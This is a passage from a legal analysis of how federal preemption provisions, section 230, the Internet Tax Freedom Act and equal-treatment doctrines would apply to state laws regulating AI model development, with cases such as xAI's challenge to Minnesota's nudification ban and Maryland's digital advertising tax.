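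Courts disagree most sharply over recommendations. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died in 2021 after TikTok showed her a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that section 230 did not protect TikTok for recommending the video. The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had earlier that summer treated a platform's choices about what to put in its feed as the platform's own expression. The Third Circuit reasoned that if recommending a video is TikTok's own speech, the recommendation is not information provided by someone else.

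The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The plaintiff's father was murdered with eight other people by a white supremacist at a Charleston church in 2015. She alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the killer by feeding him extremist material. The majority held that arranging and ranking posts is part of publishing them, just as choosing the front page is for a newspaper editor. That follows *Zeran*. It also exposes a weakness in *Anderson*, because editorial choice has always been a form of expression. If platforms lost protection whenever their choices were expression, section 230 would protect hardly anyone who selects what users see. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided the case on other grounds.

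The split concerns the boundary of publishing, and both sides accept that the duty matters and the label of the law does not.

### Text and images that an AI system produces

There is little case law on whether section 230 protects a company for what its own AI system writes or draws. The statute's wording favors the plaintiff, because a chatbot's answer is new text and the company that trained and runs the chatbot seems responsible for it at least "in part". During oral argument in *Gonzalez*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that a system that generates poetry or polemics does more than select and digest other people's content, and so falls outside the protection.

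The companies' best argument relies on precedent about older automated tools. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's search results had cut and joined two neighbouring court records so that Colin O'Kroley appeared to be involved in a case of indecency with a child. The Sixth Circuit held that section 230 protected Google, because shortening other people's text is an ordinary editorial act. That reasoning could cover a chatbot that summarises a web page, but not one that invents a crime, because no other person supplied the accusation.

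*Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a ruling on advertising tools, is closer. Scammers had used the face of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, in Facebook advertisements. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss his case under section 230, partly because Forrest alleged that Meta's own software helped assemble the advertisements. The judge ruled only on the pleadings and did not decide whether Meta was liable.

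In the best-known suits over AI output, the companies did not rely on section 230. Character Technologies argued free speech in the *Garcia* case. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had embezzled money, and OpenAI won in a Georgia court in 2025 under ordinary defamation law. A company that expected section 230 to apply would have had good reason to raise it, since the defence can end a suit before trial.

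### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

A current case tests how far a state may restrict what an AI provider's service does. "Nudification" tools turn a photograph of a person into a realistic image of them undressed. Under a Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026, anyone who owns or controls a website, application or other service "must not allow a user to access, download or use" it to nudify an image, as quoted in the Minnesota House of Representatives' *New law bans access to nudification technology*. They also must not nudify an image for a user or advertise a service that does.

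The law defines nudifying by its result. The image must show an intimate part that the original did not show, belong to an identifiable person, and be realistic enough that a reasonable viewer would believe it. The law exempts software that needs substantial technical or artistic skill from a human creator, according to Davis and Pampuch's *Act Summary* (2026). Victims can sue for damages, and the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each violation. Of the 198 legislators who voted, one opposed the bill.

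Elon Musk's company xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool generates and edits images, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's page on the case, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, lists only First Amendment arguments. They are that the law restricts speech because of its content and that it is overbroad, meaning that it forbids a great deal of lawful speech along with unlawful speech. xAI did not rely on section 230.

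xAI argued that the law was too broad. Minnesota's definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh and the breast, so the company said the ban could cover shirtless men and people in swimwear. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* reported that one of its examples was an AI image of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. The law has no exception for political, artistic or medical images, or for people who consent. It also makes a provider liable regardless of intent, even if the provider forbids nudification and enforces the rule. xAI accepted that the state may act against the spread of fake nudes, but argued that creating an image is different from distributing it and that existing laws, such as the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, restrict less speech.

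Minnesota answered most of this by describing the law as a rule about a product. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued that the ban regulates conduct by controlling whether a technical tool may have a certain feature. It said that offering the tool is not speech by xAI, and that xAI cannot speak for users it bans and has even sued for nudifying people. The state compared the technology to lock picks, an analogy from a case on software that breaks copy protection.

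The state replied to the charge of overbreadth that parody falls outside the ban because nobody would take it for real, that artists may still use Photoshop, and that a consenting adult can take a photograph. It added that a law against distribution comes too late, because the injury happens when the tool makes the image. Since xAI was attacking the whole law, it also had to show that the law's unlawful applications substantially outweighed its lawful ones. The state noted that the Constitution does not protect sexual images of children, and that xAI itself had made more than 70,000 reports to the national clearing house in 2026.

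Judge Donovan Frank decided none of these constitutional questions. He refused an emergency order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement during the suit, on 4 September. He wrote that xAI's wait of almost three months after the governor signed the bill "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI had warned of fines, costs and lost users, but he found it had not shown that these were likely to happen soon. He also held that the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. He called the constitutional issues complex and said he would address them when he ruled on the state's motion to dismiss.

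xAI appealed the same day. Frank then refused to suspend the law during the appeal, as Miller reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (2026). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, did suspend it, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, Bot Mutiny noted in *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

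A court that suspends a law during an appeal usually thinks the challenger has a fair chance of winning, so the order is a bad sign for the state, but it is impossible to tell which argument persuaded the judges. Delay evidently did not decide the matter, unlike in February, when the same court let Minnesota keep enforcing its separate law on election deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

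Musk's social network X sued over that election law in 2025, claiming that section 230 overrode it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said in an MPR News interview that rules for platforms "can only come from the federal government" because of section 230 (*Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban*, 2025). His warning is fair for laws that make platforms answer for users' posts, but *HomeAway* shows that it is too broad as a general rule. Judge Laura Provinzino threw out X's section 230 claim and left its First Amendment claim for later, MediaPost reported in *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

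xAI would have had a harder time than X with a section 230 defence. X publishes clips that its users made elsewhere, while Grok makes the image itself. xAI did describe Grok's output in its complaint as images "that users create", and a company relying on section 230 would need a judge to accept that description. But a user who uploads a clothed photograph has not supplied the nude body. By the reasoning in *Roommates.com*, xAI contributes the very thing that makes the image unlawful.

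The way xAI complied also bears on section 121. The company said it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota, and its moderation of image-editing prompts from the state rose by more than 10 percent, according to Ticong's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (2026). These changes affected the service for users in one state and did not require xAI to train a new model.

### The duty test applied to section 121

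Courts applying section 230 sort state laws by the duty they impose, not the subject they name. A judge could read section 121 similarly and ask whether a state law, in the case at hand, requires a company to develop a model in a particular way or not to develop it. Under that approach, a state could not save a rule about training by calling it consumer protection, and a developer challenging a rule about chatbots would have to show more than that the rule mentions AI.

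The duty test would fit only part of the clause, though, because Section 230 has no equivalent of the word "specifically" and no savings provision for general laws. A judge could use the test to decide whether a law regulates development, but not whether it does so specifically. Relying on the test alone would ignore the word "specifically" in the clause.

The care rule would lose the most if a court applied only the duty test, because Zeran's claim was ordinary negligence and he lost. A verdict that a developer should have filtered its training data would fail because it imposes a duty about development, even though bakeries also owe a duty of care. A verdict that the developer should have put an age check on its chatbot would stand, as the claim over the speed filter did. The judge would have to examine a lawsuit claim by claim, and a claim that a developer broke a promise about its training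 data would survive for the same reason as the claim over Yahoo's broken promise. But the word "specifically" in section 121 and the section's protection for common-law remedies would probably also save the verdict on training data.

The sale rule gains the most from this approach. A facial test would count against it because it names AI services, but Santa Monica's ordinance named booking platforms and survived. If a filter is enough to pass the state's test, a company would not be helped by arguing that retraining makes more business sense, because HomeAway and Airbnb lost with a similar argument. If only retraining would pass, the rule fails at the second step, as the claim against Grindr did.

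The training rule is easier to defend than might be expected, because a company that files the required safety plan can then train its model however it likes. In 2023 a federal judge in California accepted a similar argument in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which concerned a law that made social media companies report on how they moderate posts. He held that section 230 did not displace the law, because the law punished a failure to report and not a decision about what to publish. The Ninth Circuit blocked parts of the law a year later on free-speech grounds, without deciding the section 230 question. But the training rule forbids training until the plan is filed, whereas the California law let companies moderate posts whether or not they had filed a report. The training rule therefore makes filing a condition of the reserved activity itself, and the Supreme Court in *Gade* treated Illinois's licences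 for hazardous-waste workers as regulation for much the same reason. A state that wanted to use the reporting argument would do better to require the plan from every company that offers an AI service, on a fixed date each year, and to leave the start of training out of the rule.

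## The Internet Tax Freedom Act and equal treatment

Some federal bans let a state burden a new technology as long as it burdens the older equivalent in the same way. A judge applying such a ban has to decide what the older equivalent is, and that choice usually settles the case. The best-known example is the *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998). It covers only taxes, so it would not affect the training rule, the sale rule or the care rule. But the House took the same approach in the moratorium on state AI laws that it passed in 2025, and the tax cases show how well that approach works.

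### What makes a tax discriminatory

Congress passed the Act when online shopping was new and looked like an easy target for state and local taxes. The Act's ban originally lasted three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption*. Section 121 has the same term. Congress extended the tax ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

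With a few exceptions, the Act forbids states and cities to tax internet access at all. A city may not tax a household's broadband bill even if it taxes telephone bills at the same rate. The rule for other online business is softer. A state may tax "electronic commerce", meaning any transaction over the internet, but the tax must not be "discriminatory". (The Act also bars "multiple" taxes, where two states tax the same online sale without giving credit for each other's tax.)

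A tax is discriminatory unless the state generally imposes it at the same rate and on the same party for transactions involving "similar property, goods, services, or information accomplished through other means". A state breaks the rule if it exempts the offline version, taxes it at a lower rate, or makes a different party collect or pay the tax. The Multistate Tax Commission's *White Paper Section on Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2026), a draft from an association of state tax agencies, gives the example of a state that makes online boat sellers, but not showrooms, collect sales tax.

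The rule compares online sales with offline sales, not digital goods with physical goods. A state would break it by taxing paper books only when a website sold them. The rule would still allow a state to tax downloaded novels and exempt downloaded textbooks, because customers buy both online. The state's reasons do not matter, and the Commission points out that the Act has no exception for accidental or trivial discrimination.

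Congress did not define "similar", and no federal agency has the authority to define it. The Commission expects the word's meaning to be the hardest question in many cases. If nothing similar is sold offline, the challenge fails and the state may tax the online product.

### Web links, streaming and payroll software

Illinois passed a law requiring out-of-state retailers to collect the state's tax on purchases by Illinois residents if the retailers paid people in Illinois to link to their websites and those links brought in more than $10,000 a year in sales to Illinois customers. In *Performance Marketing Ass'n v. Hamer* (2013), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the Internet Tax Freedom Act displaced this law.

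The court compared web links with advertising in print and on the air. A retailer can put a promotional code in a magazine or a radio spot, track the sales it produces and pay for them, much as it does with a web link. Bishop-Henchman, in *Illinois Supreme Court Strikes Down Amazon Tax*, quotes the court's finding that such advertising would not trigger the duty to collect, even if it brought in the same sales. The tax on the customer's purchase was the same either way, but the Act counts the difference in who had to collect it as discrimination.

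Chicago won a case under the same Act six years later. The city had extended its amusement tax to streaming services such as Netflix, and subscribers objected that the city exempted jukeboxes, pinball machines and some live performances. In *Labell v. Chicago* (2019), an Illinois appeals court upheld the tax because streaming was not similar to the exempt amusements and did resemble others that the city taxed.

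Other rulings show how much the outcome depends on the choice of comparator. The Multistate Tax Commission lists a 2025 California decision that streaming is not similar to renting a DVD, although both deliver the same films. In 2024 a Louisiana tax board decided that Apple Music is similar to satellite radio and ruled against the state. It did so even though federal law already barred Louisiana from taxing satellite radio, so the state could not have treated the two alike by taxing both.

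*ADP v. Arizona Department of Revenue* (2023) is the closest of these cases to AI. Arizona did not tax ADP's work when ADP processed customers' payrolls by hand, but the state taxed the online software that replaced that work. The court upheld the tax because the difference in treatment came from automation, not the internet. On that reasoning, a program that does a person's job is not necessarily similar to the person's work.

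### Maryland's tax on digital advertising

Maryland enacted the country's first tax on digital advertising in 2021, over the governor's veto. The state expected it to raise about $250 million a year to help pay for schools, according to AP's *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026). The tax applies to companies with at least $100 million in worldwide revenue and at least $1 million from digital advertising in Maryland. It has four rates, according to the Comptroller of Maryland's bulletin *Digital Advertising Gross Revenues Tax*.

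| Worldwide annual revenue | Rate on Maryland digital advertising revenue |
|---|---|
| $100 million to $1 billion | 2.5% |
| Over $1 billion, up to $5 billion | 5% |
| Over $5 billion, up to $15 billion | 7.5% |
| Over $15 billion | 10% |

Suppose a company has $20 billion in worldwide revenue, including $2.5 billion from digital advertising, and 2 percent of the devices that receive its advertisements are in Maryland. Its Maryland digital advertising revenue is 2 percent of $2.5 billion, or $50 million. Its worldwide revenue puts it in the top band, so it owes 10 percent of that $50 million, or $5 million. A company that sold $50 million of print advertising to reach the same people would owe nothing, because Maryland has no statewide tax on print, billboard or broadcast advertising.

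A smaller company with $500 million in worldwide revenue and the same $50 million in Maryland would owe $1.25 million. The Internet Tax Freedom Act does not cover that difference, because both companies sell online, but the difference became an issue under the Commerce Clause.

Apple paid the tax for 2022 and asked for a refund. It compared digital advertising to newspaper advertisements, billboards, bus posters and broadcast commercials, arguing that digital advertising carries the same sort of message and merely uses the internet instead of ink or voice. A marketing consultant testified for Apple that digital and traditional advertising both have a buyer, a seller, an audience and a way of measuring results.

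The comptroller argued that digital advertising is a new industry with no offline equivalent. About two weeks before the hearing in July 2025, the comptroller published the bulletin, which limited the tax to advertising that is both visual and "programmatic". In programmatic advertising, software chooses the audience and often sells the space within milliseconds. The state's expert, the marketing professor Kenneth Wilbur, took a strict view of similarity. He would not agree that a taxi with a driver is similar to a driverless one, because some passengers care most about safety or the fare.

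In *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026), the Maryland Tax Court ruled for Apple. It called purpose "the paramount consideration" and found that all advertising has the same purpose, to get people to buy or do something. It compared the transactions and disregarded the business models behind them. The court rightly rejected the state's argument that one or two differences in how services operate should make them dissimilar. Almost every online service operates differently from its offline counterpart, so the state's test would leave little of the Act.

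The court's own test goes too far in the other direction. Jukeboxes and streaming services both exist to entertain people, so a judge who looked only at purpose would have decided *Labell* the other way. A better test may be whether customers choose between the two products. Advertisers divide their budgets between newspapers and search engines, which supports the result for Apple without implying that all entertainment is similar. The Tax Court accepted that the question might be close in the abstract and that views of digital advertising could change.

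Maryland had a stronger argument than the one about a new industry. The comptroller's bulletin interprets the tax as covering automated advertisements on cable and satellite television that never travel over the internet, and as exempting audio advertisements that do. On that reading, the state is taxing automation, as Arizona did. But the statute does not mention automation, and the court gave little weight to the bulletin, which appeared three years after the tax year in dispute.

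A state can usually satisfy an equal-treatment rule by extending the burden to the activity used for comparison, unless federal law protects that activity too, as it did in Louisiana. The Tax Court noted that it might have reached "an entirely different conclusion" if Maryland had placed a similar tax on other advertising.

### The appeal

The Maryland Tax Court is an administrative agency, and its ruling is only the first full decision on the merits. A county judge struck down the tax in 2022, but Maryland's highest court set that decision aside in 2023 because the companies had not first gone through the state's administrative process. In August 2025, the Fourth Circuit struck down a provision that stopped companies from showing the tax as a separate charge on customers' bills, but the rest of the tax stayed in force.

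On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court ordered refunds for Apple, Google and Peacock TV. It also found violations of the Commerce Clause and the Due Process Clause. In one of the three decisions it held that an exemption for news and broadcast companies violated the First Amendment, according to PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026). Maryland appealed in September, according to MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026). The appeal matters beyond Maryland because Illinois, Utah and Washington have passed similar taxes in the past year, according to TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026).

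The appeal could also affect section 121. Maryland argued that the Internet Tax Freedom Act is unconstitutional under *Murphy* because it tells states what they may not do. Section 121 has the same form. The Tax Court answered that Congress has full power over interstate commerce but not over gambling on college sports. That is a poor reading of *Murphy*, in which the Supreme Court accepted that Congress could regulate sports gambling directly. The better answer is that the Act in substance gives private companies a right, as does the airline clause that the Supreme Court approved in *Murphy*.

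### "Comparable functions" in the 2025 moratorium

The House's ten-year moratorium, which the Senate later removed, applied an equal-treatment test to nearly every kind of state rule on AI, including taxes, fees, and requirements on design, performance, documentation and civil liability. A requirement in a "generally applicable law" could stand if the state imposed it "in the same manner" on non-AI models and systems with "comparable functions".

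The phrase "comparable functions" in the House moratorium served the same purpose as "similar" in the tax statute, but it allowed fewer comparators. The tax statute allows comparison with any offline product or service, including one that people provide. The moratorium allowed comparison only with models and systems. An AI tutor could be compared with an older teaching program but not with a teacher. The moratorium also protected "automated decision systems", which the House defined broadly enough to include some ordinary statistical software, so that software could not serve as a comparator either.

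The care rule would probably have survived this wording, because negligence law applies in the same way to companies that sell ordinary software and companies that sell AI services. A verdict that a developer should have filtered its training data would have been less likely to survive. The developer would say that ordinary software has no training data, so the state imposes no such duty on anything comparable. The victim would say that the duty is reasonable care, which every software company owes. The Supreme Court's approach in *Durnell*, the weedkiller case, favours the developer's more specific description. Unlike section 121, the moratorium had no separate protection for common-law remedies that the victim could have relied on.

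The training rule would have failed because it binds only people who train AI models and is not a general law. The sale rule, as written, would have failed for the same reason. A state could have rewritten it to require the weapons test for any software service that answers technical questions, including search engines and chemistry databases. That might have met the House's condition, but the state would then have had to test thousands of low-risk services to reach the few that worried it.

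Suppose a state audits the safety plans of frontier developers and charges each of them $200,000 a year, the cost of an audit. The Internet Tax Freedom Act would not block the charge, because its definition of a tax excludes a fee for a specific service. The moratorium required a fee to be "reasonable and cost-based", and it required the state to treat AI in the same manner as other systems with comparable functions. The audit fee meets the first condition. To meet the second, the state would have to charge the makers of comparable software that does not use AI for similar audits. Fees for inspecting lifts or restaurants would not count, because neither functions comparably to an AI model. The audit fee would therefore have failed the second condition, even though it covered only the state's costs.

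A state could avoid the comparison only by making a violation a crime, because the moratorium also spared provisions that carried criminal penalties. The training rule might have survived if the legislature had made it a crime to start training without filing the plan. The House thus let states use criminal penalties, the harshest form of regulation, while blocking milder ones.

### Why frontier models have few comparators

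A frontier model can write software, translate a contract and explain a chemical reaction. Some older product, such as a translation program or a reference database, does each of these jobs, but no single product does them all. A judge would therefore find several comparators by comparing one function at a time, but none by comparing whole products. In *Labell* and the Maryland ruling, judges reached opposite results partly because they described the products at different levels of detail.

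Comparators are harder to find for safety rules, because legislators usually write them for dangers they think are new. A state defends the sale rule by saying that AI services give help with weapons that was hard for anyone to get before. If a search engine gave the same help, the state would have its comparator but would lose much of its reason for testing only AI. For many tasks the closest comparator is a human expert, but the House's wording excluded people, and the Arizona court in *ADP* did not accept that automated and manual work were the same.

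The training rule is an even clearer case. Climate simulations, like other large scientific simulations, run on similar computers and also take enormous amounts of calculation, but their function is not comparable to a frontier model's.

When nothing similar exists to compare, the side that must supply a comparator loses. Under the Internet Tax Freedom Act, the company challenging a tax has to point to something similar that the state taxes less. If it can't, the state wins, as Chicago did. Under the 2025 moratorium, a state law would have been void unless it fitted an exception, and the main exception required the state to find a comparator. A federal ban on "discriminatory" AI rules, modelled on the tax statute, would therefore leave states fairly free to regulate frontier models, while the moratorium would have stopped most such rules.

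Section 121 bans laws "specifically regulating" model development, whether or not the state treats anything else better. A developer therefore does not have to find a similar product that escaped regulation. Proving that frontier models are unique would not help a state, because a rule for a unique technology is still specific to it. Comparison would matter mainly under the savings provision for laws of general applicability. A state that required a safety plan from chemical plants and virus laboratories as well as AI developers could argue that its law was general, and its case would be stronger if the duties were the same for all three.

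## Laws that single out a subject without naming it

A legislature that expects a federal ban on AI rules could write a law that doesn't mention AI. Suppose a state requires "any firm that spends over $100 million a year on computing for one software product" to file a safety plan. This computing rule names no technology, so it passes a facial test as easily as the care rule, but it would still cover most companies that train the largest AI models.

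Federal law bars states from singling out arbitration, religion or the press, and judges have long experience with states that try to do it without saying so.

### Contracts that give up a jury trial

Many contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes such clauses enforceable, except on grounds that would defeat any contract. In *Kindred Nursing Ctrs. Ltd. P'ship v. Clark*, the U.S. Supreme Court called this an "equal-treatment principle". A state court may refuse to enforce an arbitration clause because of fraud, which can invalidate any contract, but not because of a rule that applies only to arbitration.

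Montana openly broke the principle with a law that made an arbitration clause unenforceable unless the contract gave notice of it in underlined capitals on the first page. The owner of a Subway shop relied on that law against the franchise company, whose clause appeared on page nine in ordinary type. In *Doctor's Associates v. Casarotto* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the company because Montana did not require such notice for contracts in general.

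California's rule was harder to classify. Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T over $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. Their contract required arbitration and barred class actions, in which many customers sue together. California's courts often refused to enforce such bars in consumer contracts, whether the dispute was going to a judge or an arbitrator. Justice Breyer, dissenting in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), thought this treated courts and arbitration equally. Justice Scalia, writing for the five-justice majority, compared California's rule to a hypothetical one against enforcing contracts that don't provide for court-supervised exchange of evidence. Such a rule would apply to all contracts on paper but fall mainly on arbitration in practice. He thought California's rule similarly interfered with the features that make arbitration quick and informal.

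In *Kindred* (2017), two Kentucky women each held a power of attorney, a document that let them act for a relative. Each signed an arbitration agreement when her relative entered a nursing home, and later sued the home over the relative's care. Kentucky's highest court let them sue, holding that an agent could not give up a relative's right to a jury unless the power of attorney expressly allowed it. The rule mentioned juries, not arbitration, but an arbitration agreement gives up the right to a jury, and Kentucky did not require express permission for other kinds of contract.

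Justice Kagan, writing for seven of the eight justices who took part, held that federal law displaced the rule. The Act also displaces rules that disfavour contracts which "(oh so coincidentally) have the defining features of arbitration agreements". The Kentucky judges had suggested that their rule was broader because it would also stop an agent from committing someone to an arranged marriage or to personal servitude. Kagan gave these examples little weight because such cases hardly ever arise. By the same reasoning, a state could not make the computing rule general by listing industries that never spend $100 million on computing.

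### The Hialeah ordinances

Santeria is an Afro-Cuban religion whose followers sacrifice animals at births, marriages and deaths. In April 1987 a Santeria church leased land in Hialeah, Florida, and announced that it would worship openly. The city council held an emergency session in June, and by September it had unanimously passed four ordinances on killing animals, none of which named Santeria.

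One ordinance banned "sacrifice", which it defined as killing an animal unnecessarily in a ritual or ceremony and "not for the primary purpose of food consumption". The ritual requirement excluded hunting, slaughterhouses and pest control, and the food exception excluded kosher slaughter, so the ban covered almost nothing except Santeria sacrifices.

Another ordinance adopted Florida's cruelty law, which punishes anyone who kills an animal "unnecessarily". Although that wording sounds general, the city counted hunting, pest control and euthanasia as necessary, and a Florida court had reached a similar conclusion about using live rabbits to train greyhounds.

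In *Church of Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the city's ordinances against animal sacrifice violated the First Amendment. Under the Court's rule, a law that burdens religion needs no special justification if it is neutral and generally applicable. Justice Kennedy, writing for the Court on most points, held that these ordinances were neither. The words "sacrifice" and "ritual" supported the church's case but did not settle it, because both have secular meanings. He gave more weight to "the effect of a law in its real operation" and to the pattern of definitions and exemptions that produced that effect.

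He also compared the ordinances with the harms they were meant to prevent. The city cited cruelty and public health, but hunters could take carcasses home, and the ordinances did not cover restaurants whose garbage posed the same hazard. Yet a Santeria sacrifice would have been illegal even in a licensed and inspected slaughterhouse. The ordinances did not cover enough health hazards to be health laws, and they restricted worship more than a health law would need to.

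Kennedy added that a heavy effect on one group does not always prove targeting, and that "all laws are selective to some extent". The Court declined to define general applicability exactly, because Hialeah's ordinances clearly lacked it.

The justices disagreed about whether legislators' motives matter. Kennedy described the council's debate, in which its president asked what could be done "to prevent the Church from opening", but only Justice Stevens joined that part of the opinion. Justice Scalia objected that the First Amendment concerns what laws do, not why legislators voted for them. Five justices did rely on a resolution the council had adopted, which referred to the practices of "certain religions". In *Masterpiece Cakeshop* (2018), the Court did treat hostile remarks as evidence against a state, but they came from commissioners judging one baker's case, and Kennedy noted that the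 justices still disagreed about whether lawmakers' remarks should count.

### Minnesota's tax on ink and paper

In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a tax that named an industry but not the publishers it actually targeted. Minnesota exempted newspapers from its sales tax. In 1971 it began to tax the ink and paper that publications used, though it taxed no other component of goods made for retail sale. From 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 of ink and paper each year, which saved each publisher up to $4,000 a year at the 4 percent tax rate.

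Because of the exemption, only 11 publishers owed any tax in 1974. They produced 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers. Six of the 11 paid less than $8,000. The Star Tribune's publisher paid $608,634 of the $893,355 collected, or about 68 percent.

Justice O'Connor found that the tax violated the First Amendment in two ways. It singled out the press, and its exemption singled out a few large publishers. Minnesota said it was helping small businesses, but it offered no similar relief to small firms in other industries. The state also argued that newspapers paid less under this tax than they would have under the ordinary sales tax. O'Connor answered that a government able to single out the press for lighter treatment could later treat it more harshly.

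Justice O'Connor did not need to find that Minnesota's legislature had a bad motive. The record contained no evidence of one, and the legislature had provided that recordings of its debates should not count as evidence of intent. There was more evidence of motive in Louisiana, which in the 1930s taxed the advertising receipts of newspapers with a weekly circulation above 20,000. Only 13 of at least 124 publishers had to pay. Nearly all the large papers opposed Senator Huey Long, and a circular that he and the governor sent to legislators called the measure "a tax on lying". The Court struck it down in *Grosjean v. American Press* (1936), but later opinions disagreed about whether the motive had mattered.

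To judge whether a law singles out a subject, it is useful to look at who the law still covers after every exemption is applied. A threshold or exemption is not suspicious by itself. Federal wage law exempted seamen and farmworkers but still applied to newspapers as a general law, because those exemptions were isolated. Minnesota's tax on ink and paper exempted everyone except the press, and then exempted most of the press too.

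### The computing rule

A judge could begin with the same count for the computing rule. Companies that run search engines, streaming services or online games may also spend $100 million a year on computing for one product. If 40 firms met the threshold and 10 trained large AI models, the rule would look like one for very large software businesses, but if 12 firms met it and 11 trained such models, it would look like Minnesota's exemption. The firms covered could also change from year to year as computing costs changed.

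Exemptions could narrow the rule after its first draft. Streaming companies might ask for one because they pose no danger, and search companies might do the same. Legislators could have a sensible reason for granting each request and still end up with a rule that binds only AI developers. Kennedy looked at the whole pattern of Hialeah's exemptions, and a separate justification for each would have mattered little to him.

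The definition could show more directly that the state is targeting AI. If the rule counted only computing "used to calculate a product's parameters from data", it would not mention AI, but it would use almost the same feature by which the draft Act defines an AI model. *Kindred* would be a strong precedent against that wording. A threshold based on a firm's total computing bill is safer, because the total includes the cost of running a product for customers and because firms outside AI also do heavy computing.

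The duty a law imposes may be the best evidence of what it targets. If the safety plan must explain how the firm will keep its product from helping people build weapons, a streaming company would have nothing to write, and the law would be an AI rule that happens to cover some other firms. If the plan must instead address the firm's demand on the electricity grid, the duty would make sense for every covered firm, and the state could defend the threshold as a measure of the problem.

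A law's history adds less, and its weight depends on its form. A finding in the statute that the rule is meant to replace a preempted AI law would badly hurt the state's case, because judges treat enacted text as part of the law. A speech by one sponsor making the same point would probably count for little, a view supported by the reluctance in *Virginia Uranium* to search for legislators' motives.

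Legislators can also respond to AI with a general law. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 bars anyone from reproducing an artist's voice without permission. It covers copies made by any technological means, but Tennessee plainly passed it because AI had made convincing copies easy. Bullock uses the act to show how unsettled the subject is, and he found no case that would decide whether such a law counts as generally applicable. Under the reasoning in *Lukumi*, what the law covers should matter more than what prompted it. Copying a voice by an older method is a realistic example of what the act forbids, unlike the arranged marriages in *Kindred*.

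### When a law is aimed at a few companies

A law can also name a company without being about the company's technology. In 2024 Congress made it unlawful to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control. The statute named both companies but set up a general procedure for other apps, which applied only if a foreign adversary controlled the app, it had more than a million monthly users, and the president found that it seriously threatened national security.

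In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), TikTok argued that singling it out violated the First Amendment. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and upheld the law without dissent. Citing *Minneapolis Star*, it said that a "special characteristic" can justify different treatment. TikTok's special characteristic was that a foreign adversary could use its control of the app to collect personal data on 170 million American users. Other apps also collect data, but the Court said that Congress need not solve a whole problem at once.

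The law's terms also supported that account of its aim. TikTok could stay in the country under a new owner and keep showing short videos chosen by software. The technology still mattered somewhat, because a sale was not valid if the old and new owners would cooperate on the recommendation algorithm. The justices were "especially wary" of examining Congress's motives when the bill had passed the House by 352 votes to 65 and the Senate by 79 to 18. They still concluded that Congress would have passed the law for the data reason alone.

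The Court stressed that its holding was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. So a state could not rely on *TikTok* to justify singling out AI developers. The case is more useful for showing that a judge can separate the question of whom a law targets from the question of what it is about.

Maryland once required private employers with at least 10,000 workers in the state to spend 8 percent of payroll on health benefits or pay the difference to the state. In practice the law affected only Walmart. The Fourth Circuit held in *Retail Industry Leaders Association v. Fielder* (2007) that ERISA preempted the law because any sensible employer would have responded by changing its benefit plans, which ERISA reserves for federal law. The decision did not depend on whether the law targeted Walmart.

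Under section 121, a state law that made three named AI companies pay for new power lines would target the companies but not model development. A law that made the same companies test their models before release would regulate development.

The feature a law uses to select companies is still evidence of what the law targets. Congress selected TikTok mainly by who controlled it, and Maryland selected Walmart by the size of its workforce. The training rule selects companies by how much computation a training run uses, which is a fact about development. A revenue threshold is weaker evidence, because a company can earn $500 million without training a model.

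### What a court could borrow for section 121

The savings provision in section 121 protects laws "of general applicability", the phrase at the centre of *Lukumi*. If a state relied on that provision to save the computing rule, a judge would have good reason to look at who remains covered, how the definitions work and whether the duty fits the stated harm. *Kindred* is useful because, unlike *Lukumi*, it concerns a federal statute that displaces state law.

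The full tests would be harder to transfer. The Arbitration Act requires equal treatment in its text, and the Court reads the First Amendment to demand something similar for religion and the press. The draft Act has no such rule. (The 2025 moratorium had one, so these cases would have fitted it better.)

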